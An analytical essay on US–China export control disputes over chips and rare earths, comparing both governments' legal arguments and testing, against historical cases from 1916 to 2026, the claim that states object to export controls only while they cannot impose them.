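China filed a case against the first American chip rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the provisions China invoked. Under the GATT, these are the duty to treat all members alike, the general ban on export restrictions, and the duties to publish trade rules and apply them evenly. China also invoked WTO agreements on investment measures, intellectual property and services. Ten years earlier, the United States, the European Union and Japan had invoked the same ban on export restrictions against China's rare earth quotas.

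Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, reports that China accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far. Adam Hodge, a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative (USTR), replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to TechNode (2022). USTR took the same legal position when Taiwan asked to join the consultations. The WTO case never reached a panel, and USTR still lists it as pending. Even a Chinese victory might have achieved little, because the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so a losing government can appeal and leave a dispute unresolved.

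Each government could also use the other's legal argument. Washington maintains that governments alone may judge their own security interests, and Beijing could defend its mineral controls the same way. If the chip rules violate the ban on export restrictions, as Beijing argues, so does China's licensing of gallium and rare earths unless an exception applies, because the ban covers restrictions imposed through export licences.

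In September 2025, according to Geopolitechs, MOFCOM opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into American measures against China's chip industry going back to 2018. MOFCOM would judge the case itself. On the same day, it opened an anti-dumping inquiry into American analog chips.

### How China defended its rare earth rules

When MOFCOM issued its rare earth controls on 9 October 2025, a spokesperson justified them by saying that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths, sometimes after processing, to military users (CLS Fintech, *Ministry of Commerce*, 2025). The spokesperson said others had illegally acquired Chinese rare earth technology and used it to supply such users, but named no company or shipment. The ministry said the controls were limited in scope and that it would license applications that complied with the rules.

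Three days later, after President Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on China’s Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* that the controls were lawful and "not export bans", and that any compliant application for civilian use could get approval. It also said that China had assessed the effect on supply chains beforehand and expected it to be very limited.

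The ministry called the American reaction a "double standard". It pointed out that the American control list has more than 3,000 items against about 900 on China's, and that the lowest American de minimis threshold is zero. It also complained that in the 20 days after the Madrid talks Washington had listed more Chinese companies, issued the Affiliates Rule and pressed ahead with port fees on Chinese ships.

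On 16 October MOFCOM answered American officials again in a series of posts on X. Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025) summarises the posts as a promise to approve most applications and a refusal to dismantle the controls. The ministry suspended Announcement 61 three weeks later.

In the essay that Geopolitechs translated, Cui Fan, the trade professor who advises MOFCOM, makes a more detailed case that the October controls were reciprocity rather than escalation. Cui cites the American technology analyst Paul Triolo, who compared the controls with earlier American rules and found precedents for most of them. Cui accepts that China was using extraterritorial jurisdiction, but calls it "measured" because MOFCOM applied it only to certain rare earth goods.

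### The American case

BIS says it controls chips because advanced computing has military uses and civilian Chinese buyers are hard to tell from military ones. Hodge described the 2022 rules as "targeted". Space Daily reports that China maintains their purpose is to preserve American technological supremacy.

American officials object mainly to the scale of the Chinese rules. At a joint press conference with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Washington on 15 October 2025, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the rare earth rules a "global supply chain power grab" and said they were "not proportional retaliation", according to *Officials Blast China Over Rare Earth Minerals, Reflecting Escalated Trade Tensions* (Clayton, 2025). Bessent said, "this is China versus the world." Countryman, an Australian newspaper, reports that Greer also described the controls as part of a wider plan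 to control the world's supply chains.

A former White House adviser warned that China could "forbid any country on Earth from participating in the modern economy" (Ma, *China's rare earth controls can 'forbid any country on Earth from participating'*, 2025). Japan's finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, urged the G7 to respond strongly but added that a spiral of retaliation could harm global markets (Reuters, *Greer, Bessent blast China's rare earths curbs*, 2025).

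Greer's main example was a smartphone made in South Korea and sold to Australia. In the transcript published as Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay*, he said the maker would need China's approval because the phone contains semiconductors, which may contain Chinese rare earths. Announcement 61 doesn't support this, because its annex lists certain magnets, parts containing them and sputtering targets, but not chips.

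A phone contains small magnets, some of which may include dysprosium. If MOFCOM treated the phone as a "module", an $800 model would need a licence once it contained 80 cents' worth of the listed Chinese rare earths. Few phones would come close, because their magnets weigh only a few grams and dysprosium is a small part of that. A vibration motor sold separately for $1 would need only a tenth of a cent's worth to reach the threshold, so the Korean manufacturer's parts suppliers had more reason to worry than the manufacturer did. Greer's warning about chipmaking had a stronger basis, since MOFCOM would have decided case by case whether listed rare earth goods could go to the most advanced chip plants.

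### Purpose

Both governments say their controls keep dual-use goods away from foreign militaries, but both have also restricted civilian buyers. The American chip rules apply to all of China, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in 2023 that the United States would not let China catch up. Cui cites an August 2025 proposal by Representative John Moolenaar to let China buy only chips slightly better than its own and to keep its total computing power below 10 percent of America's. The proposal openly aimed to hold back an industry, though it was one legislator's idea and not government policy.

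China's refusal to supply foreign military users fits the purpose MOFCOM gave for its controls. But Mayer Brown notes that the ministry presented the October measures as a response to both diversion and the Affiliates Rule. An American rule on Chinese companies' subsidiaries does not affect whether dysprosium ends up in a missile. In 2026 the ministry also cited the Pentagon's list and EU sanctions as reasons for listing American and European organisations.

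Bessent denied that the October controls were a response to American measures and told CNBC that China had planned them "all along". As evidence, he said that China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, had threatened in August to "unleash chaos on the global system" if the United States imposed its port fees. If Li said this, it counts against Bessent's argument, because Li was threatening to respond to the fees. China could have prepared the rules in advance and still used them as retaliation.

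China accuses Washington of overstretching national security, but the same criticism applies to China's own Export Control Law. The law protects "interests" as well as security, and it uses a concept of security that includes the economy and resources.

American chip controls are meant to hold back a capability in one country over many years, whereas China's country-specific orders mostly respond to a particular foreign measure. Beijing can fairly describe many of its controls as defensive. But MOFCOM has often claimed both retaliation and non-proliferation as reasons for the same measure, and these are different purposes.

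### Breadth

MOFCOM's comparisons and Cui's similar comparison of restricted-party lists are accurate but limited. The table gives the figures for October 2025.

| | United States | China | Missing from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the control list | More than 3,000 | About 900 | How much each entry covers, and for which destinations |
| Lowest content threshold | 0 percent | 0.1 percent | The usual American threshold is 25 percent |
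| Listed parties from the other country | 1,103 | 74 | How large the parties are and what they need to buy |

The number of items on a control list is a poor measure of how much trade it restricts, because Chinese entries can be very broad and generally apply to every destination. China's list is also growing. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in November 2024 that it had about 700 items, so if the ministry counts the same way, the list grew by more than a quarter in eleven months.

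The comparison of thresholds uses the strictest American rule and the only Chinese one. The American zero threshold applies only to certain items, so Cui is wrong to say that since October 2022 the United States has applied it to anything bound for China that contains controlled American technology. But for the chipmaking machines it covers, the American rule is stricter than Announcement 61 was for magnets.

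The value of the trade affected gives Cui stronger evidence. Citing a BIS review, Cui reports that the United States refused licences for $545 billion worth of exports to China between 2018 and 2023, or about $90 billion a year. The lost trade was probably smaller, because an application can cover more than the exporter would have shipped. Even so, American controls have so far blocked far more trade by value than Chinese controls are documented to have blocked. Greer feared what China could do if it fully enforced its rules.

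Cui also argues that China's rare earth controls discriminate less than American controls, since they apply to every country. The American regulations sort countries into groups. One of the most restricted groups has five lists, and China is on four of them. Cui says all five, but China is not on the nuclear list. Bessent treated the worldwide scope of the Chinese rules as proof that China was confronting the whole world. Both descriptions of Announcement 61 are correct, because a rule that treats all countries alike also burdens countries that have no part in the dispute. But Cui's argument does not apply to Announcement 46 or the 2026 restrictions on Japan, each of which targets a single country.

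### Reach abroad

Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Announcement 61 was an escalation. According to Cui, Doshi said the American equivalent would be to require a licence for every sale worldwide of any chip made with American technology. Cui replied by asking whether Washington would prefer China to exempt friendly countries and refuse rivals, as the United States does.

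Doshi's comparison overstates the scope of the Chinese order, which did not cover most products containing rare earths. A closer equivalent would be a worldwide licence requirement for one class of chips. BIS issued such a rule for advanced AI chips in January 2025, with exceptions for close partners, but announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Doshi was right, however, that the United States had no comparable requirement in force in October 2025. The United States claimed jurisdiction over advanced chips worldwide but let most of them go to friendly countries without a licence.

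The United States has used this kind of jurisdiction for much longer than China. Chinese officials condemned "long-arm jurisdiction" for years before they wrote their own content and production rules, which never took effect. Cui recalls that American sanctions laws of the 1990s against Cuba, Iran and Libya set off a long debate among Chinese scholars. In 2019 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a legal framework for applying Chinese law abroad, and the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 gave that policy a general basis.

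By October 2025, China therefore could not consistently object to extraterritorial controls as such. MOFCOM complained that month about "unilateral" long-arm jurisdiction, but Announcement 61 was unilateral too. Beijing can still argue that its own claims abroad are narrower. The order did cover a narrower range of goods, but the argument is weaker for the trade affected, because the order applied to sales between any two foreign countries.

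### Process

MOFCOM said it had notified "relevant countries and regions" through export control dialogues before announcing the October rules. Greer told Fox News, "we were not notified," and said Beijing had put off an American request for a phone call, according to Marine Link's *USTR and China Yet to Discuss New Export Controls by Phone* (2025). Cui suggests that both accounts may be true and that the American department which received the notice did not pass it on. This is possible, but the ministry did not give a date or name the countries it told in its statement.

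The two governments gave companies similar amounts of time. China applied its rule on Chinese-made goods at once but allowed 53 days before its rules on foreign-made goods took effect. BIS put the Affiliates Rule into force immediately but let some transactions continue for 60 days. Greer described the Chinese system as still "in draft", which was true only of the parts that had not yet taken effect.

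"Lawful" is a weak defence for either side, since both have written themselves broad powers. It is somewhat weaker for China because the lawyers Yang and Tong doubt that the Export Control Law covers foreign-made goods at all. Washington has the better case that its process is different, because it is more transparent, though not more restrained. American rules come with longer explanations and, for foreign-made goods, published tests. Bessent gave an example of how opaque the Chinese system looks to customers, saying that when American carmakers asked why magnet shipments had slowed, Chinese officials suggested a holiday as the probable reason.

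### Use as a bargaining chip

American officials had already bargained over export controls in London in June 2025, after long insisting that the controls were not negotiable. At the October press conference, Bessent suggested that the United States might extend its tariff suspension for longer if China delayed its rare earth rules. Greer acknowledged that China might partly be seeking leverage, and CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) concluded that the rules strengthened Beijing's position before the leaders met.

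Suspending the controls also weakened China's claim that its security required them. On 9 October, MOFCOM said foreign companies were passing Chinese rare earths to military users and causing "significant harm". If so, the harm did not end when the ministry suspended the controls on 7 November. The United States has the same problem with the Affiliates Rule, which it suspended that week.

Cui writes that, to keep room for dialogue, Beijing did not name the United States in its rare earth orders. Cui also recommends three practices from trade negotiations: no new restrictions during talks, gradual removal of existing ones, and no backsliding after an agreement. A government could not accept these terms for a control it believed was essential to its security. They amount to treating export controls like tariffs, which governments raise and lower in exchange for concessions.

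However, neither government has traded away all its controls. The United States kept its chip rules of 2022 to 2024, though it relaxed its policy on the H200. China kept its ban on dual-use exports to the American military and its licensing requirements for seven rare earths. The security argument is more credible for these measures than for the newer ones that the two governments suspended.

### The exchange of November 2026

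BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo Jiakun said the United States was interfering with normal trade between China and other countries. MOFCOM issued a similar statement.

Days earlier, China had extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027. One of them, Announcement 61, would have required a Japanese company to get a Chinese licence to sell certain magnets to Germany. The American rule Guo was complaining about applies to sales to Chinese customers, while Announcement 61 also covered sales in which neither the buyer nor the seller was Chinese.

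Both ministries also accused Washington of going against what Xi and Trump had agreed. That charge doesn't depend on whether China's own rules apply abroad, but the published terms of the truce weaken it. They suspended particular measures and contained no general promise to avoid new export controls. China had also tightened its own controls on drone exports to the United States in August. In the statements that Xinhua and Global Times reported, neither ministry mentioned Announcement 61, whose suspension ends in January unless Beijing extends it again.

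## Whether states object to export controls only while they cannot impose them

China condemned foreign export controls for decades, and it still does now that it has its own. A common explanation is that states object to export controls only while they lack the power to impose them. That explanation combines three claims, about when the criticism stops, what causes it and whether anyone should listen to it, and different evidence would count against each.

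| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A state stops criticising controls once it can impose them | A state that has the means, or even uses them, and goes on criticising |
| It criticised controls because it lacked the means | A state that had the means and objected anyway, or one that lacked them and did not object |
| Its criticism is therefore worthless | An objection that is right no matter who makes it |

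A simpler explanation is that states object to controls that hurt them, whether or not they could impose their own. Controls hurt weak states more often than strong ones, so in most disputes the state that is hurt is also weak. The most useful cases to test between the two explanations are those in which a state that could impose controls was itself a target.

### Theories of power and principle

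The Greek historian Thucydides gave the idea its classic form. In his account of the war between Athens and Sparta, Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos, a small island, that questions of justice arise only between parties of equal strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* recounts the weaker Melians' reply that respecting justice is useful to everyone in the longer run. Athens invaded Melos in 416 BC and destroyed it. Twelve years later the Melians' argument would have served the Athenians too, because Athens had surrendered and some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy it.

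The British historian E. H. Carr set out a general theory of how power relates to principle in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). *Realism and utopianism revisited* (2001) gives Carr's central contrast as one between realists, who derive ethics from politics, and utopians, who do the reverse. Study notes on the book by Domsalla quote Carr's sentence "Morality is the product of power." But Carr's main targets were the thinkers of comfortable powers, who taught that all nations shared the same interests. Carr thought that privileged groups sincerely believed this and that the belief helped them keep their position. If so, strong states moralise as much as weak ones, and a state that grows stronger will change its principles rather than stop appealing to them.

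Carr did not conclude that moral argument is empty. Rood (2025) points out in *E. H. Carr and Alfred Zimmern* that Carr ended his attack on utopian thinking by reaffirming that every political situation contains both morality and power. Some early readers still found the theory too corrosive. Alfred Zimmern, one of Carr's targets, objected to its apparent relativism, and Leonard Woolf and Susan Stebbing complained that Carr's term "utopian" could fit any political plan, including Hitler's. Their complaint also applies to the suspicion about export controls, because if interest is enough to discredit a Chinese objection, it also discredits the American official who calls the objection hypocritical.

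Robert Kagan, an American writer on foreign policy, applied a similar idea to the quarrels between Europe and the United States before the Iraq war. Kagan (2003) told an audience at the Carnegie Council that people with less power are less likely to use it and "less likely to consider it a legitimate activity". His essay *Power and Weakness*, which Lovink (2002) reposted in *europa, usa, nettime (kagan)*, gives the example of international law at sea. In the eighteenth century the United States was its great champion and Britain, which had the strongest navy, was its great opponent, but two centuries later Americans and Europeans had swapped positions.

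In the essay, Kagan argues that Europeans preferred law partly because they were weak, but also because they had spent half a century building a union through law and negotiation and had come to believe in those methods. A letter in the Hoover Institution's *Robert Kagan's Transatlantic* denies that Europe was weak at all, citing its combined economic output and the armed forces of Britain and France. If the letter is right, Europeans' preference for law had little to do with a lack of means.

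Work on hypocrisy instead examines why states keep professing a principle after breaking it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner called this "organized hypocrisy" in a 1999 book on sovereignty. Rulers endorse a norm such as non-interference, break it when the gain is large enough, and then endorse it again. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that even a dominant state often fails to get its way, partly because it needs other states to accept its power as legitimate. To win that acceptance, it has to state principles that it will sometimes want to break. A little hypocrisy helps it manage this conflict, but a lot destroys the acceptance. Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) adds that American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because most of the world lives within an order the United States built.

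Krasner and Finnemore therefore give a reason to expect a state to keep talking about principles while it uses its new controls, because it needs other states' consent more once it has acquired power over them.

### What counts as the power to impose a control

Testing these ideas requires defining the means to impose controls. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the shape of economic networks. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to nodes, such as banks or factories, that already have many ties, so a few nodes grow into hubs that everyone else depends on. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks wanted a cheap and secure service, but SWIFT also gave governments a way to watch payments or cut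 off a rival. Farrell and Newman call the watching a panopticon effect and the cutting off a chokepoint effect.

A state with a hub on its territory has either power only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and has laws and agencies that can direct the companies running it. Domestic norms can also limit what it does. In Farrell and Newman's example of the internet, the United States could make the big American internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for making them shut other countries out. Where several states share the hubs, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands do in chipmaking equipment, they may have to act together. No state has such power over a market with many suppliers and no central infrastructure.

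This definition improves on a count of market shares, but it is easy to misuse. A state that has a hub but no law for exploiting it may have been unable to pass one or may not have wanted to. Treating every unused hub as proof of incapacity rules out finding a state that had the means and held back, which makes it impossible to disprove the claim that states object to export controls only while they cannot impose them. A fairer test is whether a state dominates a supply that others need and could plausibly have passed the necessary rules within a year or so.

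### Britain's blacklist and America's

On 18 July 1916 Britain, then at war with Germany, published a list of more than 80 American companies and individuals with whom British subjects could not trade. The list formally bound only the British, but its effect was much wider because ships all over the world bought their coal at British ports. In a protest note of 26 July, the United States said that neutral shipping lines feared losing their coal if they carried a listed firm's goods, and that neutral bankers refused such firms loans. It called the policy "arbitrary interference with neutral trade". Britain answered that the list was purely domestic legislation.

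Farrell and Newman mention Britain in this period as an early example of their theory. Britain had a near monopoly on the infrastructure of international communication and had planned to use it against enemies in wartime. Germany tried to escape that monopoly by developing wireless.

The United States entered the war in April 1917. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October, and in December the government published its own blacklist of more than a thousand firms in Latin America, many of them in neutral countries. Frank Polk, who had signed the 1916 protest as acting secretary of state, reportedly joked to the British foreign secretary that the Americans would need only two months to become as great criminals as the British.

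This is the best case for the claim about timing, since Washington stopped protesting against blacklists at about the time it began to issue them. But it is weak evidence that the United States had protested because it lacked the means to impose controls. Britain depended heavily on American munitions, food and credit in 1916. In September of that year Congress also gave President Wilson powers to retaliate, including the power to refuse clearance to ships that discriminated against American shippers. Wilson did not use them. Between the protest and the American list, the United States changed from a neutral that lost trade through blacklists into a belligerent that wanted to stop its enemy's trade.

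### Europe and American reach

After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped exports of American equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' subsidiaries abroad and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, such as the French firm Alsthom, which made turbine parts to a General Electric design. The European Community called the extension unacceptable under international law because it applied outside American territory. Britain ordered several companies not to comply, and France ordered the local subsidiary of the American firm Dresser to deliver its compressors. Reagan lifted the measures in November.

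The European governments had the means to block the pipeline themselves. They belonged to CoCom, they ran their own licensing systems, and their companies were building much of the equipment. They objected to the American controls because they wanted the gas and the contracts, and because they denied that Washington could give orders to companies on their territory. They also accused Washington of hypocrisy, since Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981.

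In 1996 Congress passed laws that penalised foreign companies for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Union responded that November with its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists and declares that applying those laws extraterritorially violates international law. By then the EU was already applying its own competition law to conduct abroad. In 1988 its Court of Justice had upheld the European Commission's jurisdiction over foreign wood pulp producers accused of fixing the prices they charged in Europe. European lawyers could distinguish the cases, because the producers sold their pulp in Europe, while a Spanish company running a hotel in Cuba was not acting in the United States. But the EU's objection clearly did not stem from an inability to make extraterritorial law of its own.

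European governments also kept raising the objection after it had stopped working. Farrell and Newman recall that when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The EU added the sanctions to its blocking statute, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they needed access to American banks and customers.

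Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought European practice closer to American practice. Since March 2024, European exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most non-EU countries. A Turkish company that buys listed aircraft parts from a German one must therefore promise not to sell them on to a Russian airline. Since June 2024, EU companies have also had to make their best efforts to ensure that their subsidiaries abroad do not undermine the EU's sanctions on Russia.

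The EU maintains that none of this is extraterritorial, and it has kept the blocking statute. Its rule does differ slightly from an American re-export control. Under the European rule, the Turkish company's duty comes from a contract it chose to sign, and European authorities can punish the German seller for leaving the clause out. Under the American control, the Turkish company would owe the duty directly to the American government. China's end-user promise works much like the European clause, while Announcement 61 followed the American model.

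A war on Europe's border persuaded its governments to accept the kind of extraterritorial controls they had objected to in the case of Cuba. New capabilities do not explain the change, because Europe had large exports, courts and licensing offices in 1996 as well as in 2024.

### Japan and South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring an individual licence for each export of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimides to South Korea, which uses these chemicals to make chips and displays. Japan supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's imports of two of the three. In August it also removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations. The Japanese government cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls and a loss of trust. The South Korean government saw the measures as punishment for a 2018 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker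 to compensate wartime forced labourers.

Seven years earlier, Japan had gone to the WTO over China's rare earth quotas, after the disputed stoppage of 2010. Japanese firms already dominated the photoresist market in 2012, so growing strength does not explain why Japan went from challenging export controls to imposing them. The two measures also differed in law. China had capped total foreign purchases, whereas Japan set no cap and approved many applications. Still, both governments used control of an industrial material to put pressure on a neighbour, or at least gave the neighbour good reason to think so.

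South Korea complained to the WTO on 11 September 2019 and removed Japan from its own list of trusted destinations a week later, so it objected to a restriction and imposed one in the same month. South Korean companies made most of the world's memory chips, but Seoul did not use its strongest means of retaliation, which was to cut off Japanese customers. Japan lifted the chemical controls in March 2023, when relations between the two governments had improved, and South Korea withdrew its complaint. The timing suggests that the controls had more to do with the court ruling than with Korean licensing procedures.

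### States that had the means and held back

Wilson's unused powers and South Korea's memory chips both show that a government can have a means of pressure and not use it. The United States is a much larger example. American companies dominated chip design and several kinds of chipmaking equipment long before October 2022. The Obama administration nevertheless wanted a "higher wall around fewer items", according to Qiao-Franco and colleagues, and China could buy commercially available chips for civilian use. Under President Biden, officials adopted what some call the Sullivan Doctrine, after the national security adviser Jake Sullivan, which held that the United States should keep as large a lead over China as possible in key technologies. Washington had gained some new legal tools in the meantime, but the main change was in its goals.

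The Netherlands is a more doubtful case. It has restricted exports of ASML's lithography machines in step with Washington rather than to win disputes of its own. But the machines contain American parts, so the Dutch government does not have sole control over their export, and its restraint may be partly due to its dependence on the United States.

Some states that lack the means to impose export controls do not object to them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania control no chokepoint comparable to rare earths or advanced chips, and they have been among the most persistent advocates of stricter controls on Russia. They fear Russia much more than they fear setting a precedent that a larger country might someday use against them.

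Governments announce the export controls they impose but seldom mention the ones they considered and dropped, so cases of restraint are harder to find. Any list of examples will therefore make states with leverage look readier to use it than they are.

### China before and after 2020

China had a chokepoint in rare earths well before it had an Export Control Law, yet it did not restrict minerals when Washington cut off ZTE in 2018 and then Huawei in 2019 and 2020. It did signal that it could. In May 2019, days after Washington added Huawei to the Entity List, Xi Jinping visited a magnet company in Ganzhou, and the *People's Daily* warned Americans not to underestimate China's ability to strike back. But China imposed no new mineral controls for four years, and MOFCOM left its own Unreliable Entity List empty until February 2023, more than two years after issuing the rules for it.

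The argument that China lacked the means to impose controls is partly right if means include institutions, as Farrell and Newman require. Before 2020 Chinese officials could stop minerals at the port, but they had no general system for identifying the foreign end user of a mineral or following it through a third country. A cutoff aimed at American firms would have leaked through Japanese traders or hurt Japanese manufacturers. The WTO ruling of 2014 had also made quotas harder to use. These gaps partly explain why China waited, but a government able to draft a de minimis clause in 2017 could have passed a simpler law on minerals well before 2020 if it had been in a hurry. Beijing was also negotiating a trade deal with Washington in 2019 and stood to lose customers if it restricted exports.

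China's growing capacity to impose export controls explains fairly well when it began to impose modern ones, but it explains much less about why China objected to other countries' controls. China objected when it had almost no leverage, when it had rare earths but few export control laws, and when it had both the rare earths and the laws, so its changing capacity cannot by itself explain the objections. For most of that time, the United States and its allies restricted sales to China, which fits the simpler explanation that states object to controls that hurt them.

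Qiao-Franco and colleagues note that Beijing also remains critical of sanctions against Iran and North Korea, which is some evidence that China objects to more than the controls that harm it. But Chinese companies trade with both countries, and the United States first penalized ZTE for selling to them, so the criticism may still reflect self-interest. A better test would be whether Beijing condemned a control that did China no harm and that a friendly government had imposed on another country, since self-interest would be a poor explanation for that objection.

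China has continued to criticize American export controls since gaining the capacity to impose its own. In November 2026, a year after issuing and suspending Announcement 61, it condemned the American remote-access rule as "long-arm jurisdiction." One could still defend a milder claim, that a state with new powers gives up the particular objections that would embarrass it. Cui Fan has moved in that direction by defending Chinese extraterritorial rules as "measured" rather than denying that they are extraterritorial, but the foreign ministry still calls American rules "long-arm jurisdiction," as it did before China had any of its own.

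### Retaliation, learning and a wider idea of security

If lack of means does not explain China's earlier restraint very well, something else must have led it to change course. Each of the three main explanations suggests a different kind of control.

A retaliating government should act soon after a foreign measure, target the state responsible and relent when that state does. Qiao-Franco and colleagues describe a similar "relational logic", in which China adjusts its measures to what other states do, above all the United States. Announcement 46 fits this pattern, as does China's listing of ten American companies after the Pentagon added to its own list. The ban on exporting rare earth refining technology fits poorly because it applied to every country. China imposed the 2026 restrictions on Japan in response to a statement about Taiwan, not a Japanese export control.

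If China learned from American export controls, its own rules should resemble them. RSIS observes that China compressed eight decades of American export control development into just over five years and wrote down exactly what it needed. China's 50 percent ownership clause appeared in October 2025, ten days after the American one took effect. Its 2017 draft had an American-style content rule before the bans on ZTE and Huawei. Learning therefore explains the form of the Chinese rules and why some of them predate the quarrel, but not why Beijing used them when it did, since a government can study an adversary's methods for years without adopting them.

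A state that adopted controls because its view of security had changed would impose them without provocation and keep them even when the other side made concessions. Xi set out his "holistic" concept of national security in 2014, well before the worst of the dispute. The licensing of seven rare earths has survived every truce so far, and the draft controls on large AI models would restrict Chinese companies as well as foreign buyers. RSIS sees this as a disadvantage for China, since its own firms now face scrutiny of their technology transfers and acquisitions. The United States made a similar change when it moved from preventing the spread of weapons to preserving a lead in computing.

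The 2025 truce helps separate these explanations. China suspended its October controls when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which suggests that it valued them largely for retaliation or bargaining. It kept the April licensing, but a government that was only retaliating might have done the same, because Washington kept its chip rules. A clearer test would be whether China still licensed dysprosium for every buyer after the United States removed those rules. If it did, retaliation could no longer be the main reason.

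All of these explanations can also apply to a single order. Officials may have copied the design of Announcement 61 from American law, wanted it because they had come to see rare earths as a security matter, and published it in October 2025 because BIS had just issued the Affiliates Rule. None of this requires that China once objected to American controls only because it had none of its own.

### What a charge of hypocrisy can prove

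If a Chinese official says that no state should control foreign companies' sales to each other, an American can accurately reply that China wrote a rule to do exactly that in Announcement 61. The reply shows that China broke the principle or never fully held it, but not that the principle is false. If the principle is sound, both governments have violated it. Philosophers use the term *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", for the mistake of answering an argument by pointing to the conduct of the person who makes it.

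Courts routinely decide whether a state's law applies abroad without considering whether the objecting state has similar laws. In 1982 a Dutch court heard a case about the pipeline sanctions. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union because, it argued, American law forbade the delivery. The court found that none of the grounds on which international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad covered this sale, and ordered Sensor to deliver. The Netherlands belonged to CoCom and had its own export controls, but this did not affect whether the United States had jurisdiction over the contract.

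Likewise, China's own mineral licensing gives the United States a good debating point against China's WTO complaint about the chip rules, and perhaps the basis for a counter-complaint. It does not settle whether the chip rules break the treaty.

A government's hypocrisy matters when others have to rely on its word. A foreign manufacturer cannot check before applying whether MOFCOM will keep its promise to approve civilian applications, and a Chinese buyer cannot check an American assurance that a control is narrow and has nothing to do with holding China back. In such cases, a government's past conduct is evidence about whether to believe it. Past conduct is also evidence about motive, but a government can raise a sound legal objection for entirely selfish reasons.

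A state can condemn American export controls and impose matching ones on the United States without contradicting itself if it believes that no state should use such controls first but that a state targeted by them may respond in kind. China could defend Announcement 46 this way, since its limits on minerals applied only to American buyers. The defence fails for Announcement 61, which also covered sales between countries that had no part in the dispute. It would cover the 2026 measures against Japan only if Beijing counted the Japanese prime minister's remarks in parliament as an attack.

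Other governments can also use a state's professed principles against it. China said in its 2021 white paper that export controls should be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and officials may have meant this chiefly as a rebuke to Washington. A Japanese or Dutch official can now quote the paper when MOFCOM lists a company for reasons unconnected with how the company used Chinese goods. Finnemore's argument implies that such complaints do China some harm, because a government that wants others to accept its power has to care whether they believe what it says.
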